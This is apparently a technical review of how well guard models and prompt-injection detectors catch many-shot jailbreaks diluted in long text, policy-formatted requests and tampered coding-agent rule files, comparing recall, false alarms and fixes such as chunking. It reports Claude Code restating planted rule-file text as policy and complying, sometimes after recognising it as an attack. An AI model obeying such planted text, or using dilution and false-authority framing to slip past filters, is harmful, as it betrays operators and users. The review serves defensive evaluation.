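Prompt Guard caught every handwritten jailbreak but very few of those that a language model had refined. The handwritten prompts came from a public collection, so Prompt Guard's training data may have included similar ones. A high score on well-known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch new ones. Gradient Cuff had the highest average recall of these four, but it flagged 8.3% of ordinary harmless instructions, more than any other filter that Wang and colleagues tested.

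Judges based on general models have improved since then, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In *BELLS-O*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while recall stayed at about 77%. On three of the four sets of jailbreaks, the typical general model caught more attacks than the typical specialised filter.

The results for prompt injection are less consistent. In *BELLS-O*, PIGuard, a small classifier, caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. In *Confidently Wrong*, the general model was the strongest detector overall, ahead of the small classifiers. The two studies used different collections of attacks, and a small classifier's performance probably depends more than a general model's on whether its training data resembled the attacks in the test. It is therefore hard to predict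 from either study how a given classifier would handle an unfamiliar style of prompt, including a new version of Policy Puppetry.

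## Detecting many-shot attacks in long inputs

A many-shot prompt with hundreds of examples is conspicuous. It is very long, it repeats the same question-and-answer layout, and it has harmful content almost everywhere. But harmless prompts can share each of these signals:

| Signal | Harmless prompts that share it |
|---|---|
| Great length | Contracts, books, program code |
| Repeated dialogue | Pasted chat logs, interview transcripts, long sets of worked examples |
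| Harmful content in many places | Labelled abuse reports, court records, crime fiction |

A prompt with all three signals is more suspicious than a prompt with one, though even the combination has innocent uses. A moderation team might paste in 200 abusive chats and ask the model to sort them by type. That prompt differs from a many-shot attack mainly in its replies, because the attack shows an assistant helping with harmful requests. A rule that counts question-and-answer pairs cannot detect that difference. It also cannot rely on the official role tags, because attackers can make up substitutes, as the tests of tag removal on Llama assumed. The filter therefore has to judge the content of a very long text, but most guard models were trained on short ones.

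### How much recall guards lose

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how text length affects guard models. They took short samples that earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe and added passages from English Wikipedia until each text had between 256 and 32,768 words. They placed the sample at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between. To keep the filler harmless, they first removed any passage that a set of guards had flagged. They then ran 13 open guard models on 30,400 of these texts. Two of the models have a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 configurations.

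From the shortest to the longest texts, the guards' recall on unsafe samples fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe samples they wrongly flagged rose by only about 1 point. The table shows the recall of seven configurations, including the strongest and the weakest, and their false-positive rate on the longest texts.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positives, 32,768 words |
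|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest of the 13 models, lost only 15 points. Size alone does not explain this, because the second largest, Llama Guard 4 with 12 billion parameters, fell from 55.5% to 7.3%. Scores on short text are also poor predictors of scores on long text. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard scored within two points of each other on short text but 66 points apart at 4,096 words.

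On the longest texts, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs could not be read as a verdict. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error, which lowered WildGuard's recall and raised its false-positive rate. An operator could instead treat unreadable outputs as flags, which would catch some of the missed attacks but also block many harmless documents.

The choice of Wikipedia as filler does not seem to have caused the decline. In a smaller test on six of the guards, recall also fell by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 points with program code and 33 points with Chinese text. In prompts of about 16,000 words, the guards' recall was 31 points higher when the harmful sample was at either end than when it was further inside.

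### Dilution and length

Adding harmless text to a harmful request makes the text longer and the harmful share of it smaller. This fall in the harmful share is called dilution. A 128-word harmful request makes up half of a 256-word text but only 0.4% of a 32,768-word text.

Chen and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the Wikipedia test with a test that repeated the unsafe sample until it filled the whole text. The repetition test has the same range of lengths but no dilution. The averages below count each of the 13 models once.

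| Test | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text around the unsafe sample | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Unsafe sample repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Dilution was therefore the main cause of the decline, although length alone also reduced recall. *Confidently Wrong* found similar evidence with a prompt-injection classifier from Protect AI. Putting an injected instruction inside a harmless document lowered the classifier's score, whereas meaningless padding of the same length raised it.

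A plain many-shot prompt is more like the repetition test than the Wikipedia test, because each added example contains harmful text, so the harmful share of the prompt hardly changes. We therefore expect guards to lose some recall on long many-shot prompts, but much less than on a single harmful request in a long document. This is an inference, because the repetition test used copies of one sample rather than an invented dialogue.

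*LongGuard* reports tests of six of the guards on 320 many-shot prompts, averaging about 26,000 words, and 960 prompts with a harmful instruction inside harmless text, averaging about 4,600 words. Both sets used the same 80 harmful goals from HarmBench.

| Guard | Recall on many-shot prompts | Recall on harmful instructions in harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 100.0% | 92.5% |
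| PolyGuard 7B | 99.7% | 75.7% |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 80.6% | 53.5% |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 75.6% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 72.7% |
| Average | 73.6% | 65.0% |

Five of the six guards caught a larger share of the many-shot prompts than of the others, even though the many-shot prompts were nearly six times as long on average. The exception, YuFeng-XGuard, gave no readable verdict in 88% of cases, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the examples in the prompt. A long series of examples can apparently lead a guard model, too, to continue the dialogue instead of judging it. The other five guards had an average recall of 86% on the many-shot prompts and 63% on the others. This supports the inference and is broadly consistent with the tests by Peng and colleagues, in which Llama Guard 2 caught every plain many-shot attack.

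The inference is much weaker for the longest prompts. Average recall on many-shot prompts fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% in the longest group, which had prompts of up to 58,000 words. Since Qwen3Guard caught all 320 prompts and PolyGuard missed only one, the other four guards must have caught only about one in ten of the longest prompts on average. The repetition test stopped at 32,768 words, so it could not have shown a collapse beyond that length. Anthropic's longest attacks on Claude 2.0, at nearly 70,000 tokens, were roughly 50,000 words long. An operator whose service accepts prompts that long should test the guard at the full length, because good results at 4,000 words are weak evidence of how it performs on much longer prompts.

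### How harmless text changes the verdict

Chen and colleagues examined the internals of the same six guards to find out why dilution hides harmful text. A guard's verdict depends on its attention at the last token before it answers. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the more weight harmless tokens get, the less is left for harmful ones.

Suppose a text contains 200 harmful tokens, each attracting ten units of attention, and every harmless token attracts one. With 100 harmless tokens, the harmful ones get 2,000 of 2,100 units, or 95% of the attention. With 40,000 harmless tokens and the same ten-to-one ratio, their share falls to 2,000 of 42,000, or about 5%.

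The six real guards followed this pattern in a milder form. Between 256 and 32,768 words, the harmful sample's share of attention shrank by a factor of 3 to 5. This changed the guard's margin:

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

These scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities for its next word. If the guard chooses only between these two words, a margin of 2 means an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −1 means 27%. As the filler grew, the margins on harmful texts shrank in all six guards. In several guards, many margins fell below zero, which changed the verdict to "safe". In the repetition test, the harmful text kept its share of attention and the margins did not generally decline.

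After Chen and colleagues controlled for length, attention was also correlated with margin (0.65), and margin with recall (0.83). To test for causation, they hid everything except the harmful sample from the guards, which raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2% on texts of about 8,000 words or more. When they kept an equal amount of random filler instead, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the text helped only if the harmful part remained.

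The 5% of heads that gave the harmful sample the most attention accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. The researchers then selected the heads that most consistently attended more to harmful text than to filler, and multiplied their attention to the harmful sample by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. The selected heads therefore contribute to the verdict, but the modest gain suggests that other factors matter too.

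Dilution can also affect detectors that read the protected model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 50 tokens score 8 and the rest score 0, the average is 4 in a 100-token prompt but only 0.04 in a 10,000-token prompt. The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts was possible but cost more than ten times as much.

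Kramár and colleagues had more success with probes that use the highest score in the prompt instead of an average, because harmless text doesn't lower the highest score. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini. Their main experiments cover only cyberattacks, though an appendix applies the probes to other subjects and models.

### Truncation and reading windows

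Some filters miss harmful text because it falls beyond their maximum input length, which is often 512 tokens for small classifiers such as Prompt Guard 2. If the operator sends a longer prompt, the software may truncate it, or cut off everything past the limit. A filter that reads only the first 512 tokens of a 70,000-token prompt checks about 0.7% of it.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) ran Protect AI's classifier in this way on 19 bundles of files containing attacks on AI agents. The classifier flagged none of the bundles, though it flagged all three plain jailbreak phrases used as controls. Truncation could explain the missed attacks, but the paper did not establish whether they lay within the first 512 tokens, so the classifier may have processed some of them and still failed to flag them.

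Truncation does less damage when the harmful content runs through the whole text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a guard that compares each new prompt with 100 labelled examples, using both text embeddings and a language model's activations. The embedding part used only the first 256 tokens. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens from a content-safety benchmark, it had an AUC of 0.81 with one model's setup and 0.76 with the other. The activation part used the whole prompt but did little better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.55. The labelled examples were all short, and activations at the end of a long prompt looked quite different from those at the end of a short one.

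Ronchetti tested pieces from different places in the long prompts to explain why the truncated part worked surprisingly well. The first, middle and last 256 tokens were almost equally informative, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.83 for the first model. The same should be true of a plain many-shot prompt. But an attack may not begin with harmful text, and a filter that reads only the opening would miss a harmful request that comes later.

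### Chunking and attention sharpening

Chunking avoids both truncation and dilution. The operator splits the prompt into pieces, has the filter score each piece separately, and flags the prompt if any score exceeds the threshold. A 128-word request makes up 0.4% of a 32,000-word document but a quarter of a 512-word piece. The pieces often overlap slightly, so a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them.

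Chunking works particularly well against many-shot prompts because the filter gets many chances to detect the attack. Suppose a weak guard recognises only 30% of harmful pieces. If ten pieces are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Each piece also contains only a few examples, so the guard is less likely to be influenced by the dialogue.

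Chen and colleagues tested chunking with chunks of 64 to 512 words and no overlap. In the version they recommend, the guard first checks the whole text, then checks chunks only if it finds nothing. The system sets the chunk size based on the length of the text, using settings fitted on part of the benchmark.

Their alternative, attention sharpening, changes the guard itself. It divides the attention scores in the selected heads by a number below 1 before the model converts them into weights, which increases the relative differences between the weights. Dividing by 0.5 squares the ratio between any two tokens' weights. In the example with 40,000 harmless tokens, each harmful token would get 100 times as much attention as a harmless one instead of 10 times, and the harmful part's share would rise from 5% to 33%. The method does not require locating the harmful text first, because these heads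 already give it more attention.

The table shows the averages for the six guards. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct), so both missed attacks and false alarms lower it.

| Measure | Guard alone | With chunking | With attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on many-shot prompts | 73.6% | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| Recall on harmful instructions in harmless text | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
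| F1 on samples within Wikipedia text | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| False-positive rate on samples within Wikipedia text | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Text processed at 32,768 words | 1 × | 2.9 × | 1.8 × |

Across five benchmarks, chunking improved the main score by an average of 22 points and sharpening by 13. With chunking, all six guards, including YuFeng-XGuard, detected every many-shot prompt, so the pieces were recognisable as harmful even where a guard had failed to detect the full prompt. The gains were small for guards that already handled long text well, and PolyGuard's average score did not improve.

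Chunking works with any guard, including one rented through an API. Sharpening requires access to the guard's attention heads, so it works only with open models. Sharpening costs less than chunking and raises fewer false alarms, but it seems weak against many-shot attacks, since it raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall only from 10.6% to 31.6%.

The many-shot test contained only attacks, so its perfect recall does not measure false alarms on similar harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues did not report how often chunking flags a long harmless set of examples or a pasted chat log, which an operator would most need to know. Chunking can also miss an attack whose evidence is spread over several chunks. In Ronchetti's test of whether an answer matched a distant passage, scoring by window lowered the AUC from 0.61 to 0.56.

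### False alarms from many pieces

Every piece of a harmless prompt is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the false-positive rate for a prompt of N pieces is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A 70,000-token prompt splits into 137 pieces of up to 512 tokens. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per piece and errors are independent, the false-positive rate for the whole prompt is 1 − 0.999¹³⁷, or about 13%.

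| False-positive rate per piece | Per prompt of 10 pieces | Per prompt of 137 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 13% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 75% |

To keep the false-positive rate at 1% for the 137-piece prompt, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 13,600 harmless pieces. To measure a rate that low, the operator would need a test set with many times 13,600 harmless pieces.

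Real errors cluster in certain prompts. A novel about a poisoner may trigger the filter in twenty chapters, while a tax guide never triggers it. Clustered errors affect fewer prompts than independent ones would. If errors clustered perfectly, the rate per prompt would remain 0.1%. The rate cannot exceed 13.7% (137 times 0.1%) under any pattern, so the independent case is close to the worst one.

But the assumed 0.1% per piece is optimistic. Chen and colleagues report that, with fixed pieces of 512 words, the six guards flagged 14.2% of harmless texts when the text fitted into one piece and 34.9% when there were 64 pieces. If the harmless sample accounts for the same 14.2% in both cases, the added Wikipedia pieces had a false-positive rate of roughly 0.4% each. At that rate, about 45% of harmless prompts with 137 pieces would trigger an alarm. With 512 pieces of 64 words, the guards flagged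 75.5% of harmless texts.

False positive rates can be much higher on technical text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the injection detector PIGuard flagged 24.6% of excerpts from harmless software documentation, and Protect AI's classifier flagged 9.8%. Many of the excerpts that PIGuard flagged were full of tables, badges and links. Removing the formatting code is easy and reduced the rates to 5.6% and 4.2%, but these are still far too high for a prompt with 137 such pieces.

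Operators can reduce the problem by choosing the threshold on whole prompts instead of single pieces. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) did this with a detector for instructions planted in web pages. The detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the page. With a threshold chosen on pages from the training data, it had an F1 of 90% to 98% and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless pages, depending on the page format. The threshold may still need to vary with length, because a page with 100 windows has more chances of a high score than a page with five. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* that their injection detector needs a threshold adjusted for length.

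For many-shot attacks, the operator could also require more than one flagged piece before flagging the whole input. If each of 137 pieces has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of two or more false flags is 0.9%, compared with 13% for at least one. A plain many-shot prompt would usually still be flagged, since most of its pieces are harmful. The benefit would be smaller in practice because false flags cluster. A single harmful request in a long document could also get through. Ronchetti found some support for a similar compromise on long prompts, where averaging the two highest window scores gave a slightly better AUC than using only the highest (0.828 against 0.815).

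### Injected instructions in long documents

In indirect prompt injection, unlike many-shot jailbreaking, a few planted sentences may be the only suspicious part of a long document. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They used four tasks that companies and universities already give to language models: reviewing research papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising e-mails. For each task, they made 100 synthetic documents and also used real ones, such as rejected conference papers and Enron e-mails. The planted text claimed to come from somebody in authority and asked for a particular outcome, such as a high score for a paper.

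The table gives the range over the four tasks for seven of the detectors on the synthetic documents.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 2–63% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 95–100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 15–87% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 79–100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 86–100% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0% | 0% |
| A classifier based on DistilBERT | 100% | 100% |

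The last two detectors are useless here because one flagged nothing and the other flagged everything. The two detectors missing from the table failed in the same ways. PIShield, which uses a language model's internal features, did best on code review, with 87% recall and no false alarms, but it caught only 15% of the injections in e-mails. The results on real documents were similar. Each task had 100 documents, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of these gaps are far larger.

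Prompt Guard 2 flagged up to 95% of harmless documents, far more than the 1% in Meta's own test. But in *Confidently Wrong*, the same filter gave scores near zero to instructions inside documents. The studies used different documents and attacks, and may have handled text beyond the filter's 512-token window differently. An operator should check how the software handles long text before relying on any published figure.

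Liu and colleagues also tried segmentation (chunking). They split each document into pieces and counted the document as an attack if the detector flagged any piece. Smaller pieces increased recall but caused many more false alarms, and larger pieces had the opposite effect. No detector reached a good balance between recall and false alarms at any size.

This result is compatible with the gains from chunking in *LongGuard*, though it looks less encouraging. Chunking removes dilution, but it helps only if the filter can distinguish harmful from harmless text within a single chunk. Guard models can often do this with openly harmful content. The injection detectors had a harder task, because a planted request for a high score contains nothing dangerous, and ordinary e-mails and code reviews also contain many requests. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded with windows of 512 tokens, probably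 in part because its developers trained it on pairs of web page excerpts with and without a planted instruction.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues used the same paper and attack but varied the amount of harmless text around the planted instruction. They tested PromptLocate, a defence that detects an injection, finds the planted passage and removes it. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when the model received only the paper's abstract, 19% with two more sections and 45% with the full paper. The researchers caution that dilution may not be the only cause, since the planted instruction's position relative to the real one may also matter.

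## Detecting instructions disguised as configuration

A Policy Puppetry prompt can be short enough to fit whole into even a small classifier, but filters have difficulty distinguishing it from the harmless structured text that developers routinely send to language models. Developers paste in settings files when debugging, along with XML and JSON, two common formats for data in labelled fields. Applications also send structured text, because the tools a model calls often return their results as JSON.

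### Format, authority and the request underneath

A filter could examine the prompt's format, any claim to authority that the sender lacks, or the request itself, regardless of layout.

Suppose a software company runs a support chatbot. A customer pastes in the settings file of a backup program, which has headings and lists of what to copy and what to block, and asks why the program skips her video folder. Another user asks for instructions that the model is safety-trained to refuse, but formats the request as a policy and claims it comes from the chatbot's operator. The table shows how a filter based on each signal would treat these two messages and three related ones.

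| Message | Format | Claim of authority | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file with a question about a skipped folder | Wrongly flags | Passes | Passes |
| Policy-shaped request for forbidden instructions | Flags | Flags | Flags, if it recognises the request |
| Similar text in a format the filter does not cover | Misses | Flags | Flags, if it recognises the request |
| Policy-shaped order to write love poems instead of giving support | Flags | Flags | Misses, unless it knows the chatbot's purpose |
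| Draft policy from a developer who wants the wording checked | Wrongly flags | May wrongly flag | Passes |

Format is the weakest signal because relying on it causes both missed attacks and false alarms. McCauley and colleagues name XML, INI (a simple settings format) and JSON only as examples of formats an attacker could use. A rule for one format would miss attacks written in the others, and a rule for all of them would flag every settings file.

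A claim of authority is more informative, because the operator knows where each piece of text came from. The real policy is in the system prompt, so a user's message presented as the operator's policy is either a quotation or a false claim. The filter therefore needs the source of the text as well as its wording. It also has to distinguish giving an order from discussing one, or it will flag the developer who wants her draft checked.

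The request itself is the best signal for detecting jailbreaks, since a request for weapons instructions is just as forbidden in a settings file as in a plain sentence. It is less useful for detecting prompt injection, where the request may be harmless. *PromptSleuth* (2025) addresses this by using a language model to identify the purpose of the text and flagging any shift away from the intended task, however the attacker words it. For example, a request for a love poem would be suspicious in a support chat but not in a poetry app.

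### False alarms on harmless technical text

*Passing the Test You Trained On* measured how often detectors flag harmless tool outputs, the text an AI agent gets back from a program it has called. The outputs came from two agent test suites, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and those from τ-bench were in JSON.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | 30.1% | 66.9% |
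| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (two sizes) | 0.6% and 0.0% | 0.0% |

Protect AI's classifier flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, so a test on ordinary text would not have revealed the false positives on tool outputs. The outputs that detectors flagged contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed something about a password. Agents usually call several tools per task, so a task is more likely to be flagged than a single output. If each flag stopped the agent, Protect AI's classifier would have halted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard, which flagged 29.5% of the outputs, would have halted 59.8%.

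The other detectors in the table show that structured text need not cause false alarms. Detectors ranked similarly on both test suites, so an operator can learn a lot from running a detector on a sample of the application's own tool outputs. The test should also include attacks, because a detector that flags nothing would have no false positives but would miss every attack.

Tool outputs differ from e-mails in both content and format, so either could have caused the false alarms in this comparison. *BrowseSafe++* comes closer to isolating format. It tested detectors on the same web pages in three formats: HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) and an accessibility tree (the page outline that browsers provide for screen readers). Every version contained the full planted instruction, yet recall dropped by 14 to 16 percentage points on the Markdown version. Of the attacks that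 the open model GPT-OSS detected, it flagged 18.5% in only one of the three versions. Format can therefore make a detector miss an attack as well as raise a false alarm.

Vocabulary can also cause false positives. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, including discussions of security that contain no order to override anything. Even at the settings that produced the fewest false positives while keeping F1 at 95% or more, every type of detector flagged well over 10% of such prompts from outside sources. A higher threshold would not have solved this, because the strongest detector scored many of these prompts as near-certain attacks.

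Training on harmless examples of this kind nearly eliminated false alarms on the benchmark's own curated prompts, but most of the false alarms on the outside prompts remained, even with more examples. The paper's hypothesis is that detectors learn words and layouts that accompany attacks in their training data but are also common in legitimate security writing. The remaining false alarms on unfamiliar prompts fit this hypothesis well.

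*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a milder problem, in which its combined defences restricted or flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of the affected texts contained language resembling instructions, such as documentation of system commands. The system could correct some of these errors by checking the model's reply, because a manual that explains a command does not usually make the model behave unexpectedly.

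### Tampered rule files for coding agents

The published measurement closest to Policy Puppetry concerns rule files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project. Programmers often download these files from public collections. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmless rule files from public repositories and made a tampered copy of each, adding text meant to get the agent to use an attacker's software package in place of a legitimate one. They ran five detectors on all 200 files.

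| Detector | Method | Tampered files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | Small classifier | 100% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Small classifier | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether the file distracts a model from repeating a secret key | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | GPT-5 as judge | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | Classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 11% |

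PIShield had the best balance, missing about as many attacks as PromptArmor with a third of the false alarms. With 100 files in each group, the difference between 20% and 21% of attacks missed could easily be chance, but the difference between 34% and 11% in false alarms is too large to be. Wang and colleagues consider even PIShield's 11% too high for practical use. They attribute PromptArmor's false alarms to the fact that rule files consist of instructions to an agent, which a judge looking for instructions can mistake for injections.

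Rule files are hard to filter because two of the three signals are missing. A harmless file and its tampered copy have the same format, and both have real authority because the programmer installed the file to direct the agent. Only the request differs, and a preference for one software package over another looks ordinary. A list of approved packages would probably catch this attack more reliably than any filter that reads the text.

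Policy Puppetry should be easier to detect in this respect, because a user who types a false policy into a chatbot has no authority over the chatbot, and the request is often openly harmful. The miss rates for rule files are therefore a poor estimate of those for HiddenLayer's prompts. The false-alarm rates are more relevant, because they measure how often detectors flag harmless text that contains instructions for a model.

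Even those rates may not apply to other documents. Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel both flagged a much larger share of the harmless documents in *LongPIBench*. A single attack method produced all the tampered files, so the results are little evidence of how the detectors would handle other planted text.

The same study shows how much a model defers to text that looks like policy. It traced how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled 87 programming tasks with a tampered rule file. In 22 of them, the agent restated the planted text as a policy and complied. In three, it recognised the text as an attack and complied anyway. It refused out of suspicion in only 16.

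*BrowseSafe++* found a similar gap between recognising an attack and resisting it. Across 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed during a task were ones it flagged when asked only to detect attacks. This is a good reason to check for attacks separately before the task begins, even if the same model does both.

### Configuration-style injections in PIArena

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested defences against instructions planted in documents. They used 1,700 examples from 13 datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. The planted instructions had realistic aims, such as promoting a product or falsely telling the user that a subscription had expired.

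In one test, the planted text was the plain instruction. In another, an attacking model rewrote the instruction in ten styles, including one that imitates a block of system configuration, and revised it after failures. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. The task score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the system did its real job without an attack.

| Defence | Task score without an attack | Success of plain instructions | Success of rewritten instructions |
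|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 56% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 72 | 27% | 79% |
| Prompt Guard | 66 | 30% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 26% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0% | 1% |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 50% | 92% |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 4% | 21% |

The first four defences block any document they flag. PromptArmor tries to remove the planted passage, and SecAlign++ trains the main model to ignore instructions in documents. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked most harmless documents. No defence in the table both preserved the task score and stopped most of the rewritten instructions.

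These figures combine the results for all ten styles, and the test counted an attack as successful if any version worked. Prompt Guard's 92% could therefore include many successes for configuration-style text or very few. A breakdown by style would be more useful for judging defences against Policy Puppetry.

The task scores provide further evidence on false alarms, since a blocked document produces no useful answer. PIGuard reduced the code completion score from 61 to 50, a loss of 18%, compared with an average loss of about 3% across all the datasets. Prompt Guard hardly affected code completion, but it cut the score on questions about passages from web searches from 97 to 51. Technical text is therefore not always the hardest for a detector, so an operator has to test each detector on the text the application handles.

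Geng and colleagues also tested documents that contained planted false facts instead of instructions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard. Such a document contains no suspicious request for a filter to detect, because the user's own question already supplies the request.

Neither the rule-file study nor *PIArena* tested HiddenLayer's own prompts. Both concern text planted in files or documents, whereas a Policy Puppetry user types the text directly. HiddenLayer sells its AISec Platform as an answer to the technique, and its *Why AI Systems Are at Risk* claims that the platform detects prompt injections and jailbreaks. The firm does not appear to have published the platform's recall or false-positive rate on Policy Puppetry prompts. A demonstration that the platform flags the published prompt would not show how it handles new ones or how many harmless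 settings files it flags.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to separate what the user wants (the goal) from how the prompt presents it (the framing) by reading the protected model's activations. A request for help cheating in an exam has the same goal whether it is a plain question or part of a film script.

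The researchers built a collection of 6,269 prompts to teach a small network to distinguish a prompt's goal from its framing. They started with known jailbreaks and harmless prompts, then had GPT-4.1 put the same goal into new framings and new goals into the same framing. This produced more than 86,000 pairs of prompts with a shared goal and more than 89,000 with a shared framing.

The network converts the model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training rewards the network for producing similar goal lists when two prompts share a goal, and similar framing lists when they share a framing. It also discourages overlap between the lists and requires them together to contain enough information to reconstruct the original activations. The protected model's weights stay unchanged.

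The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. From about 1,200 harmless prompts, it learns the directions in which harmless framings usually vary, and keeps enough of them to account for 80% of the variation. It then gives each new prompt a score:

score = ‖z − PPᵀz‖²

Here z is the framing list after the detector subtracts the average for harmless prompts and rescales the result so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction. PPᵀz is the part of z that lies along the usual directions, and the score is the squared length of the remainder, z − PPᵀz. The detector flags the prompt if the score is above the 95th percentile for harmless framings.

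Suppose there are three directions and the first two are the usual ones, so the score is the square of the third coordinate. A prompt with z = (1.2, −0.5, 0.4) scores 0.4² = 0.16, and one with z = (0.8, 0.3, 3) scores 3² = 9. If the third coordinate follows a standard normal distribution, the 95th percentile of the score is 3.84, so a detector with that threshold flags only the second prompt.

FrameShield has two versions, both of which read a model's activations. One reads the layer that best separates harmful from harmless examples, and the simpler one always reads the last layer. On the researchers' own prompts, the first version classified 74% to 94% correctly across eight open models, and the simpler version 58% to 82%. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, classified 59% to 75% correctly and did better than the simpler version on Llama 2 7B.

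The separation of goal and framing was only partial. In Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and differences in goal explained 18%. The researchers deliberately allow some overlap because not every goal fits every framing, but this much overlap means FrameShield may be responding partly to harmful goals. That would make it less dependable on new goals than its design suggests.

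Farzam and colleagues do not report how FrameShield performs on prompts written like configuration files, though it seems suited to detecting Policy Puppetry, which gives a forbidden request an unusual framing. FrameShield flags any framing unlike those of its harmless examples, whatever the request. If those examples include no settings files, the customer with the backup problem could also get a high score. An operator could reduce this risk by adding the application's own harmless files to the examples, but a wider range of normal framings might also let more attacks through.

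### Separate channels for trusted and untrusted text

Goertzel and Yibelo (2025), in *PICO*, propose redesigning the model so that a user's text can't pass for the developer's. PICO would process the system prompt and the user's text in separate parts of the network, instead of in one sequence, and training would leave the system prompt's part unchanged. A gate would then combine the results:

combined = a × S + (1 − a) × U

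S is the network's representation of the system prompt, U is its representation of the user's text, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a should be low enough for a harmless message to have its normal effect, and close to 1 for an attack, so that the model responds almost as if it had received only the system prompt. It is the highest of three scores: a learned baseline, a score from a component trained to recognise attacks, and a score from a database of known threats.

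PICO's mathematical guarantee depends on the gate value, a. The distance between the combined representation and S is (1 − a) times the distance between U and S. If U and S are 10 units apart, a gate value of 0.99 keeps the result within 0.1 units of the system prompt, but a value of 0.3 leaves it 7 units away. The guarantee therefore applies only to attacks that the gate detects, so PICO still has to solve the same problem as an input filter.

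Separate channels would keep a message disguised as a policy file in the user's channel, so the model would not have to infer its source from tags in a shared sequence. This should help most when the message conflicts with the developer's instructions, as in HiddenLayer's healthcare chatbot example. Like the instruction hierarchy, separate channels would help less against a harmful request that the system prompt does not forbid.

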